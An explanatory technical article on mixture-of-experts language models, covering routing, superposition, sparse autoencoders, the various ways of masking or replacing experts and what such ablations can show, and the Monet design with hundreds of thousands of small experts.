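# Steering a transformer by masking experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, and the evidence on whether experts stand for single concepts

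## What are experts, routers and single-concept units?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them on any one input. This is now the dominant design among large language models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts.

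Engineers adopted the mixture-of-experts design to save computation. It also interests researchers who study how models work internally, because each expert is a separate part that they can switch off, swap for another or favour to see how the model's text changes. How much control this gives depends on what an expert stands for, and the published evidence on that conflicts.

### The residual stream

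A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard architecture for such models, keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. This vector is called the residual stream. In gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, it has 2,880 entries and passes through 24 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

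Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's vector alone. Neither part overwrites the stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified and without the rescaling steps, a layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(h').$$

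After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Since every part only adds to the vector, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of the layers' outputs. Removing a part means dropping its term from this sum. The effects are harder to describe because later layers take the altered vector as input, so their terms change too.

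In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, the feed-forward block is one network, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, the function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately (for instance by setting negative ones to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the block's neurons, and the block computes all of them for every token.

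### From one block to many experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this one block with $N$ smaller ones. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs. The dense model had a feed-forward block 8,192 neurons wide. The mixture-of-experts model had 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each and used 8 of them per token. Both therefore used 8,192 neurons per token, and the computation per token hardly differed, though the mixture-of-experts model stored far more weights. It matched the dense model after about a third as many training tokens.

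A small learned map, the router, determines which experts a token goes to. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix and so obtains one score per expert, $s = W_r x$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}.$$

Top-k routing then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Only those experts run. The layer multiplies each of their outputs by its weight and adds the results:

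$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is $p_i$ for a selected expert and zero for every other. The vector $y$ goes into the residual stream, just as the dense block's output would have.

If a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, only the first two experts run. They keep their weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 is dropped. OLMoE works this way. gpt-oss selects the experts first and applies the softmax only to their scores, so the same example would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to one.

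Two models recur throughout the research on this subject, OLMoE-1B-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 64 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters, total | 6.9 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters, used per token | 1.3 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Softmax taken over | all 64 scores | the 4 selected scores |
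| Possible sets of experts in one layer | about 4.4 billion | 35,960 |

Both use one eighth of their experts for each token. This share is the routing sparsity, and a smaller share means sparser routing. Each token always gets a blend of experts rather than a single specialist, and the last row of the table shows that the number of possible blends is very large even when the number of experts is modest.

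Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores, so that the routed experts don't all have to learn the same common material. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed experts, and it uses six of the routed experts for each token (*Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, 2025). OLMoE has no shared experts because including one made results slightly worse in Muennighoff and colleagues' trials.

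Nearly all such models are trained with some form of load balancing, a penalty that grows when the router sends most tokens to a few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that without it, the first layer of a test model initially sent every token to a single expert, and later made substantial use of only two of its eight or more experts. They suspect that load balancing may also keep experts from specialising, because it pushes the model to use them equally even though topics do not occur equally often in text.

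### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

To say what a part of a network stands for, we would like to find a single concept it responds to. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". A neuron is monosemantic if it stands for one concept. For example, a monosemantic neuron for "blue" is active for that word and otherwise inactive, and manipulating it moves the output towards or away from blue things.

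Most neurons in language models do not stand for a single concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Switching it off to make a model forget cities would also damage the model's handling of dates and code.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by having concepts share units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in a very small network trained to compress five input features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it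 kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage interference. The network can tolerate this as long as features are rarely present together, because a nonlinear function filters out small leaks. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and the leaks between them can be much smaller.

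It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in those models as a hypothesis, and they note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because other work has found that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. This matters for experts because, if crowding were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, a layer with more neurons, or one that uses fewer of them at a time, should be less polysemantic almost automatically.

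### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained after the fact on the activations of the first, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write it as

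$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the language model, and $z$ is a longer vector whose entries are nearly all zero. In Lasy and colleagues' variant, $\sigma$ keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to $\hat{x}$. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers label a feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active.

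To steer with a feature, one adds a multiple of its direction $d$ to the residual stream while the model writes, $x \rightarrow x + \alpha d$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the text towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away, provided that the feature has the causal role its label suggests. Barez and colleagues report that many SAE features are substantially more monosemantic than neurons, but also that many may be illusory or have no causal role. Training an autoencoder for every layer of a large model also takes a lot of compute.

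### The hope, and four ways to read it

Experts could be a shortcut to steering, because they already exist when training ends and the model itself computes the weight $g_i$ with which each one contributes. If every expert stood for a single concept, we could find the expert for a subject and set its weight to zero, and the model should lose that subject and keep the rest. Some researchers have built models with this in mind, including Monet, which has hundreds of thousands of small experts in each layer.

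Ordinary mixture-of-experts models have too few experts to give each concept its own. OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts across all its layers and gpt-oss-20b has 768, whereas sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from large models. Lasy and colleagues make the same argument about micro-domains, their term for fine-grained kinds of input such as a particular topic or syntactic construction. There are far more micro-domains than experts in any layer, so several must share an expert. An expert's label could therefore at best be broad, such as "medicine", and even that requires the micro-domains sharing the expert to be related.

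The count does not settle the matter, because "this expert is monosemantic" can mean at least four different things.

The claim that an expert stands for a single concept can be about the *neurons inside the expert*. In most current models, an expert computes a list of neuron activations, $\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$, and then its output, $E_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h}$. (Swish is a smooth approximation of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.) Each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ is one neuron's activation, and we can ask the same questions about that neuron as about one in a dense model.

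The claim that an expert stands for a single concept can be about the *expert's output*, the whole vector it adds to the residual stream. In this sense, the expert does one recognisable job whenever it contributes something substantial. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, warn against inferring this from the router's weights, since a selected expert may still produce a vector close to zero and so have little effect on the token.

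The claim that an expert stands for a single concept can be about the *router's decision*, meaning that all the tokens sent to the expert have one thing in common. One can study this by looking at those tokens, without examining what the expert computes.

The claim may instead concern an *expert path*, the sequence of experts that process a token across several layers. For example, one expert might receive time expressions and words about exhibitions, while an expert in the next layer receives time expressions and the names of fish. Neither expert has a single subject, but a token that visits both is probably a time expression. Ye and colleagues use the example of the colon, which can introduce a list, separate hours from minutes or mark a type in Python code, and they follow the different routes it takes in each role. They track only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, which leaves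 out most of the experts that process the token.

One of these claims can be true without the other. For example, an expert might receive closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language) and the names of rivers, with half its neurons active only for brackets and the other half only for rivers. Its neurons are monosemantic, but the router's decision to use it is polysemantic. Researchers could therefore correctly describe the expert either way, depending on whether they tested its neurons or its routing.

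Much of the disagreement in the literature is verbal, because the papers examine different things. Herbst and colleagues examine neurons and outputs and conclude that experts are interpretable units. Lasy and colleagues examine routing and conclude that an expert handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains. Ye and colleagues agree that single experts are polysemantic but argue that a path has one meaning. Some of the conflict is substantive, though, because Herbst and colleagues also say that whole experts specialize narrowly, which is hard to reconcile with the random-looking mixture of inputs that Lasy and colleagues describe.

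Single-concept neurons are not enough for someone who wants to turn off one concept by masking an expert. Masking the imaginary expert above would remove its help with both brackets and rivers, even if each of its neurons handled only one of them.

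## What happens when an expert is masked or replaced, and what can that show?

To find out what an expert does, researchers can remove it and see how the model's text changes. They call this masking or ablation. There are several ways to remove an expert, and for the same token in the same layer they can give results that differ greatly, even in sign.

### The interventions on one small layer

Take the layer from the previous section, with four experts, router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. Suppose that one direction in the residual stream pushes the text towards some concept, and that the four experts' outputs along this direction are 4, 1, −1 and 0. If the layer applies the softmax to the selected scores only, as gpt-oss does, experts 1 and 2 run with weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Along the concept direction, the layer adds

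$$0.731 \times 4 + 0.269 \times 1 = 3.19.$$

Nearly all of this comes from expert 1. The table shows what the layer adds after various interventions on that expert.

| Intervention on expert 1 | What contributes, with its weight | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| None | expert 1 (0.73), expert 2 (0.27) | 3.19 |
| Output zeroed after selection | expert 2 (0.27) | 0.27 |
| Output zeroed, other weights rescaled | expert 2 (1.00) | 1.00 |
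| Score set to minus infinity before selection | expert 2 (0.73), expert 3 (0.27) | 0.46 |
| Expert 3 substituted in its slot | expert 3 (0.73), expert 2 (0.27) | −0.46 |
| Its average output, say 0.5, substituted | the average (0.73), expert 2 (0.27) | 0.63 |

*Zeroing after selection* lets the router select experts as usual and then drops expert 1's term, leaving only expert 2's, with a weight of 0.27. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) measured the importance of single experts this way in *From Observation to Intervention*. In normal operation the weights in this layer always sum to one, so some of the effect may come from the layer's output being unusually small rather than from losing anything specific to expert 1. *Rescaling* avoids this by dividing the remaining weights by their sum, which here gives expert 2 a weight of 1.

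*Masking before selection* sets expert 1's score to minus infinity, so the router selects the expert with the next-highest score instead. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) used this method in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* and confirmed that selections of the masked experts fell from thousands to zero. The layer still runs two experts with weights that sum to one, so it works much as it normally would, but the change in output reflects both the removal of expert 1 and the addition of expert 3. If expert 3's output had been 4 instead of −1, the layer's output under the same mask would have been 1.81 instead of 0.46.

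The result also depends on whether the mask is applied before or after the softmax. In a model such as OLMoE, which applies the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, the intact layer would give 2.81. Setting expert 1's score to minus infinity before the softmax gives 0.42, because the softmax redistributes its weight among the other three experts. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax but before selection gives 0.15.

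*Replacement* puts something else in expert 1's slot and keeps the slot's weight. If expert 3 fills the slot, the layer runs the same two experts as when expert 1 is masked before selection, but with their weights swapped, so the output has the opposite sign. The substitute can also be a stored vector. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, a critique of causal methods in interpretability, Mueller (2024) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts a component's average output over ordinary text, from patching, which inserts its output on some other input. He adds that researchers generally do not consider zeroing principled unless zero is the component's default value. Experts are a borderline case because an expert contributes exactly zero to the tokens the router does not send it, which are most tokens, but zero is not a normal value on the tokens it does receive.

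*Rewriting the output weights* changes the expert itself. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models in which each expert writes along a single direction, then replaced that direction in an expert associated with geography. The probability of geographic words fell by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. The router chooses experts before they run, so the edit doesn't change its choice in that layer, but it affects every token the expert receives afterwards.

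*Adding a bias to the router scores* makes chosen experts more or less likely to run. te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, a method for adjusting a model's safety behaviour, replace the scores $s$ in layer $l$ with

$$\tilde{s} = s + \sigma_l\, b.$$

The vector $b$ holds one number per expert, positive to favour the expert and negative to disfavour it. The factor $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the scores in that layer, included because some layers have much larger scores than others.

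Lowering an expert's score with a bias changes the layer's output gradually until another expert replaces it, when the output jumps. Lowering expert 1's score by 1.5 reduces the output from 3.19 to 2.13, and as the reduction approaches 2, the output approaches 1.81. Beyond 2, expert 3 scores higher than expert 1 and replaces it, and the output drops to 0.46. Because only two experts can run, raising one expert's score can also push another out. Raising expert 3's score by 1.5 makes it replace expert 2 and gives an output of 2.11.

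### What determines the size of the effect

Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, a method for permanently deleting experts to save memory, worked out exactly how much a layer's output changes when it loses one expert. They hold the layer's input fixed and assume that the selected weights $g_i$ sum to one. If the layer rescales the surviving weights and no new expert moves in, the change is

$$y - y_{-i} = \frac{g_i}{1-g_i}\,\big(E_i(x) - y\big),$$

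where $y$ is the intact output and $y_{-i}$ is the output without expert $i$. In the example, this is $2.72 \times (4 - 3.193) = 2.19$, the difference between 3.19 and 1.00.

The effect of deleting an expert depends on the distance between its output and the blend, not on the output's size. Song and Zheng give the example of three equally weighted experts with outputs of 8, 3 and 10, whose average is 7. Deleting the expert that outputs 8 moves the average by only 0.5. If the last output is −10 instead of 10, deleting the expert that outputs 8 moves the average by 3.83, and the least harmful deletion is now the expert that outputs 3. The weights and the sizes of the outputs are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to identify the least harmful deletion.

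If the next expert $r$ moves in, the change becomes

$$\frac{g_i\big(E_i(x) - y\big) - g_r\big(E_r(x) - y\big)}{1 - g_i + g_r},$$

where $g_r$ is the weight of the new expert on the same scale as the original weights. The new expert can make up for the loss or add to it. In the example it adds to it, and the total change is 2.73.

A small effect is therefore ambiguous, because the expert may have had little weight or the others may have been producing nearly the same output. Adding up the separate effects of removing several experts also does not predict the effect of removing them together. In the example, masking only expert 1 before selection lowers the output by 2.73, and masking only expert 2 raises it by 0.21. These effects add up to a drop of 2.52, but masking both experts lowers the output by 3.92.

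### Why replacement is simplest with one expert per token

Most of these complications disappear when k = 1. If the softmax covers only the selected score, the chosen expert always has a weight of 1, and the layer's output is that expert's output. In the example, the intact layer would give 4, and putting expert 3 in the slot would give −1. There are no other weights to adjust or experts to push out. Masking the chosen expert before selection is the same as substituting the runner-up, which gives 1. Zeroing it leaves no output from the routed experts, so there is nothing to rescale.

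If the softmax comes before selection, the researcher still has to decide whether the substitute gets the original expert's weight of 0.64 or keeps its own weight of 0.09. Either way, the comparison involves only two experts.

In OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, replacing an expert changes only part of the layer's output, which blends the outputs of several experts. Isolating one expert's effect is harder in Monet, because its experts share components and changing the weight of one also affects others. Using a single expert per token also makes it hard to remove just one concept. That expert does everything the layer does for the token, so removing it also removes routine work such as grammar.

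### Effects in later layers

The formulas above hold the layer's input fixed. In a real model, masking an expert in one layer alters the residual stream that every later router receives, so it can change which experts run in later layers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, traced this influence. Since the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, the router score of expert $n$ is also a sum, with one term for each earlier component $c$:

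$$s_n = \sum_c w_n \cdot \tilde{o}_c,$$

where $w_n$ is the router's row of weights for that expert and $\tilde{o}_c$ is the component's output after normalisation. (Li and colleagues apply the original normalisation factor to every component, which makes the terms approximate once one of them is missing.) A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score has no influence on the selection. One that adds very different amounts can reorder the experts.

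Li and colleagues removed the contribution of each layer-1 expert in OLMoE in turn (they number the layers from 0 to 15) and measured how far the top eight experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9 moved them far more than removing any of the other 63. When they zeroed expert 9's output, the strong influence that layer 4 normally has on later routing disappeared. Zeroing a comparison expert in layer 1 had no visible effect of this kind. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4, and that the two together shape the routing from layer 5 onwards.

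Someone who masked expert 9 and saw the model lose some ability could not attribute the loss to expert 9 alone, because the mask would also have changed what many later experts received. By contrast, when Li and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked of the eight selected experts with one the router had not selected, even the one ranked last, the pattern of influence on later routing hardly changed. They attribute this to redundancy among the selected experts. These experiments measured routing, so they do not show how much the model's text would have changed.

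Later components can also hide the effect of removing a component by compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when the researchers switched off one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts. The finding concerns attention layers, not experts. Li and colleagues tentatively identified one attention head in OLMoE as a backup that takes over when the heads that usually supply a name are switched off.

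### How much a single expert matters

Engmann and colleagues measured how much removing an expert raises a model's loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.1 means that this probability falls by about 10%.

One experiment removed OLMoE's active experts in a single layer at 500 positions in Wikipedia text, starting with the one with the highest weight. The average results in the six layers tested were as follows.

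| Layer | Loss increase, one expert removed | Two removed | Seven of eight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

Outside the last layer, the model did almost as well with one active expert as with eight. Removing one expert from an earlier layer should therefore have little effect on most text, whatever the expert stands for.

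However, the averages obscure large effects at a few positions. With seven experts removed from the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02, but at the worst 5% of positions the loss rose by at least 2.63, which divides the probability of the correct token by at least about 14. A concept may occur in only a small fraction of the text, so researchers looking for one need to measure the effect where it occurs.

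Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics reveal which experts matter. At each of 200 positions per layer, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as how often the model uses them or how large their outputs are. They then zeroed the top-ranked and bottom-ranked experts in separate runs and compared the damage. They tried four statistics in five layers of each of three models, and none reliably identified the more important expert. The weight the router gave the expert on that token did so in only one case, the last layer of OLMoE. With 200 positions per test, they could have missed small effects, but the result is a good reason not to infer that an expert matters for chemistry just because the router sends it a lot of chemistry text.

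They argue that pruning methods based on such statistics succeed mainly because nearly any choice of experts is harmless in the early layers. Song and Zheng's results suggest that this holds only up to a point. They deleted experts throughout GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 64 experts per layer, and averaged its scores on nine benchmarks. The intact model scored 44.8. Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts reduced this to 40.4, and deleting the least-used half reduced it to 27.9. When RAZOR chose which experts to delete, the scores were 44.5 and 40.1. So a model can lose many experts with little harm, but the choice of experts matters when they are deleted in every layer and for every token.

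### Four things a mask should show

Suppose that masking an expert makes the model worse at chemistry. To conclude that the expert stands for chemistry, we need more than this.

1. The target behaviour falls. The researcher should define it in advance, and preferably measure it in more than one way.
2. A broad range of other behaviours does not fall. Otherwise the mask may simply have damaged the model.
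3. Masking an equally active expert chosen at random does less. Otherwise the loss of any working expert might explain the result.
4. The expert does little else. Outside the concept, the router should seldom select it, or its output should be close to zero when it does.

Salomone and colleagues applied something close to the first three requirements to Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere that uses eight of the 128 routed experts in each layer for each token. They picked six families of 16 experts each, based on how strongly the router favoured them on a given kind of text, and recorded their hypotheses before masking anything. A family passed if masking it raised the loss on its own kind of text more than masking random sets of 16 experts did, and if the loss on any related kind of text rose by at most a third as much.

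| Family masked | Rise on its own text | Threshold from random masks | Largest rise on related text | Limit (one third of own rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 |
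| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these figures, but Spanish passes by only 0.002 and code fails by only 0.009. When Salomone and colleagues took sampling error into account, only Arabic still passed. A full-precision copy of the model gave the same result.

Masking five of the six families did more damage to their own kind of text than random masks did. On this comparison alone, the researchers could have reported five specialised families instead of one. Random masks were also harmful, with a threshold as high as 0.64 for Arabic text, so a rise of 0.5 after masking a supposed Arabic family would not have been evidence of specialisation.

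The results also depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the behaviour. Masking the mathematics family looked selective when they measured the likelihood of correct solutions. When they had the model solve problems, its score fell by 16 percentage points on only 25 mathematics questions and by 11 on only 80 questions testing general knowledge and reasoning. Masking the code family made code much less predictable to the model but did not change its score on 60 programming problems, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

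Even the Arabic result has gaps. The selectivity figures compare languages only with other languages and skills only with other skills, so they do not rule out that masking the Arabic family also damages mathematics. The random sets had as many experts as the Arabic family, but the router selects the family more often on Arabic text, so masking it removes more of the experts in use there. A better comparison would be a set that the router selects just as often on Arabic text but also selects on all other text. If masking that set damaged Arabic equally, the extra damage would come from how much the experts were used and not from anything specific to Arabic. The result also comes from masking 16 experts together, so it does not show what any one of them does.

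Checks for effects on other behaviours should cover more than test scores. When Song and Zheng used RAZOR to delete half the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the benchmark average fell only from 61.6 to 58.7, but the reduced model hit the output length limit more often than the intact one.

### Taking part in a concept and serving only that concept

An expert can meet the first three requirements even if most of the tokens it processes are unrelated to the concept. Suppose a test text has 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are about chemistry. The router sends an expert 600 of the chemistry tokens and 5,400 of the others, and masking the expert raises the loss by 0.5 on each of these 6,000 tokens.

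The average loss on chemistry rises by $600 \times 0.5 / 1{,}000 = 0.30$. On everything else it rises by $5{,}400 \times 0.5 / 99{,}000 = 0.027$, about a tenth as much. An equally active expert with no subject preference would receive 6% of the tokens in each subject, so masking it would raise the chemistry loss by only 0.03. Masking the first expert therefore harms chemistry much more than masking this random control does, and it leaves other text nearly unaffected. Yet 90% of the tokens the expert processes, and 90% of the total damage, are outside chemistry. This doesn't show in the averages because only 1% of all tokens are about chemistry.

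Suppose also that all 5,400 of the other tokens come from recipes, which make up 6,000 tokens of the text. Masking the "chemistry expert" then raises the loss on recipes by 0.45, more than on chemistry. A researcher would see this by testing recipes separately, but not by looking only at the average over all other text.

This expert contributes to chemistry but also does other things. Masking experiments are good at showing that an expert contributes to a subject, because they only need to find that performance on that subject drops. Showing that an expert serves only one subject requires knowing everything else it does, which no finite set of tests can cover. It helps to examine a large sample of the tokens that the router sends to the expert, since this can reveal uses that nobody thought to test.

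Whether an expert handles one subject or several matters a great deal for the claim that it is monosemantic, and for anyone who hopes to remove a subject without side effects. It matters less to someone who only wants to steer. If the aim is to make a model worse at chemistry and nobody will use it for recipes, masking an expert that handles both is good enough.

### When masking changes nothing

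If masking an expert has no effect, the simplest explanation is that the expert was not running, so it may still be related to the concept. Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked four experts that they had labelled by what each writes to the output. Blocking the expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking the one for places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

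The same problem weakens their random control. Blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect, but the router selects only four of 1,024 experts at a time, so a random expert would very probably have been idle anyway. The control therefore does little to strengthen the results for time and place. This is why the comparison expert has to be as active as the one being tested.

The other common explanation is that another expert duplicates the masked one. Mueller points out that when several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing, so ablation misses all of them. In the small layer from the beginning of this section, if expert 2 also had an output of 4 along the concept direction, the intact layer would give 4.00. Zeroing expert 1 and rescaling would still give 4.00, even though expert 1 had been supplying nearly three quarters of the output. Masking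 before selection can also hide a duplicate, because the replacement expert may be the duplicate. In models with shared experts, those experts may also supply the missing output.

Researchers can count how often the router selects the expert on the test prompts to see whether the mask had anything to remove. They can also mask the expert together with the ones most similar to it, which can expose duplicates. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that blocking the time expert with 99 of its neighbours had the same effect as blocking it alone, so it had no duplicate among them. When researchers mask a group of experts in a larger model, they also need to mask a random group as a control, because Salomone and colleagues found that masking 16 arbitrary experts already does noticeable harm.

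## What does masking remove from a model with hundreds of thousands of small experts?

Masking might be more precise in a model with many more, much smaller experts, if each expert learns something narrow. Researchers trained such models first on images and later on language, and both times used masking to find out what the experts had learned.

### An earlier test on images

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, designed a layer that can run thousands of experts at once, which they call μMoE. Each expert is a single matrix $W_n$, and the layer computes

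$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n z,$$

where $z$ is the input and $a_n$ is the weight of expert $n$. There is no top-k selection. The weights come from entmax, a relative of the softmax that sets many of them to exactly zero. To save memory, the experts all draw on one stock of simple matrices, which each expert mixes in its own proportions. For a layer with 128 experts that sorts images into 1,000 classes, this reduces the number of parameters from 98 million to about 1 million.

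To measure how specialised the experts were, the researchers set one expert's matrix to zero and recorded how much accuracy the network lost on each class. If $y_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ before the removal and $\hat{y}_c$ the accuracy after it, the relative loss is $d_c = (y_c - \hat{y}_c)/y_c$. The polysemanticity score of expert $n$ is the distance between its list of losses and an ideal list, which has a 1 for the class that suffered most and a 0 for every other:

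$$p^{(n)} = \lVert d^{(n)} - \mathbb{1}^{(n)} \rVert_2.$$

An expert scores 0 if removing it wipes out one class and doesn't affect the others, and 1 if removing it wipes out two classes.

Oldfield and colleagues added such layers to two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO, and trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average score fell steadily as they raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,024. The images that individual experts processed fit this trend. In a model with 32 experts, one expert processed alligators, limousines and a quilt, whereas many experts in a model with 256 processed only a single class or a coherent broader category.

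The score has weaknesses, however. If removing an expert lowers accuracy on one class by a tenth and changes nothing else, that expert scores 0.9, almost as bad as one whose removal wipes out accuracy on two classes. A falling average can therefore mean that experts serve fewer classes or that each removal does more damage. The charts of individual experts suggest that both happened. The average also leaves out every expert whose removal changed nothing. Some of the fall comes simply from having more experts, because 1,000 classes divided among 32 experts is about 30 each, while 1,024 experts could take one each.

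Image classification is also an unusually easy case, because the training labels already define the concepts. The same researchers had no such labels when they trained small language models based on GPT-2, so they could only look at examples. In a model with 256 experts per layer, they found one expert for compound adjectives and another for equality and comparison operators. But when they listed the top tokens for the first few experts, without selecting which ones to show, some mixed several themes.

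Oldfield and colleagues also tried to steer a larger version with 2,048 experts per layer. For each expert, the router stores a vector that it compares with the token's vector. The researchers added one expert's stored vector to the layer's input at every token, which makes the router favour that expert but also changes the input to all the experts. The model then continued a sentence about the biggest issue in today's world by writing about the weather, police violence, programming or foreign politics, depending on the expert. The researchers chose these four experts by hand and acknowledge that many others did not steer the text in any interpretable way.

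### How Monet makes 262,144 experts out of 1,024 halves

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts per layer. They argue that experts in ordinary models each cover unrelated concepts because there are too few experts.

Storing hundreds of thousands of experts separately would be impractical. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Monet, the residual stream has 2,048 entries and each expert has 16 neurons, so 262,144 separate experts would need about 17 billion parameters in every layer. Monet instead stores half-experts and combines them.

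In the *horizontal* version, a layer has 512 bottom halves, which read from the residual stream, and 512 top halves, which write to it. Any bottom half can go with any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The expert made of bottom half $i$ and top half $j$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j.$$

The matrix $U_i$ turns the token's vector into 16 numbers, $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero and squares the others, and $V_j$ turns the result into an output for the residual stream. The two $b$ terms are learned constants. Together, the halves have about 34 million parameters per layer.

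Each Monet layer contains 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, a common feed-forward width for a dense model with a residual stream of this size. Monet has hundreds of thousands of experts but an ordinary number of neurons because the experts share them. For example, experts (3, 5) and (3, 9) contain the same 16 neurons with the same activations, and differ only in what those neurons write to the residual stream.

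The *vertical* version cuts each expert the other way:

$$E_{ij}(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V^{11}_i & V^{12}_i \\ V^{21}_j & V^{22}_j \end{bmatrix} \sigma\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} U^1_i \\ U^2_j \end{bmatrix} x + \begin{bmatrix} b^{11}_i \\ b^{21}_j \end{bmatrix}\right) + \begin{bmatrix} b^{12}_i \\ b^{22}_j \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here the left half $i$ and the right half $j$ each supply eight of the neurons. All sixteen neurons influence the whole output, but the weights of half $i$ produce the output's first 1,024 entries and the weights of half $j$ produce the last 1,024.

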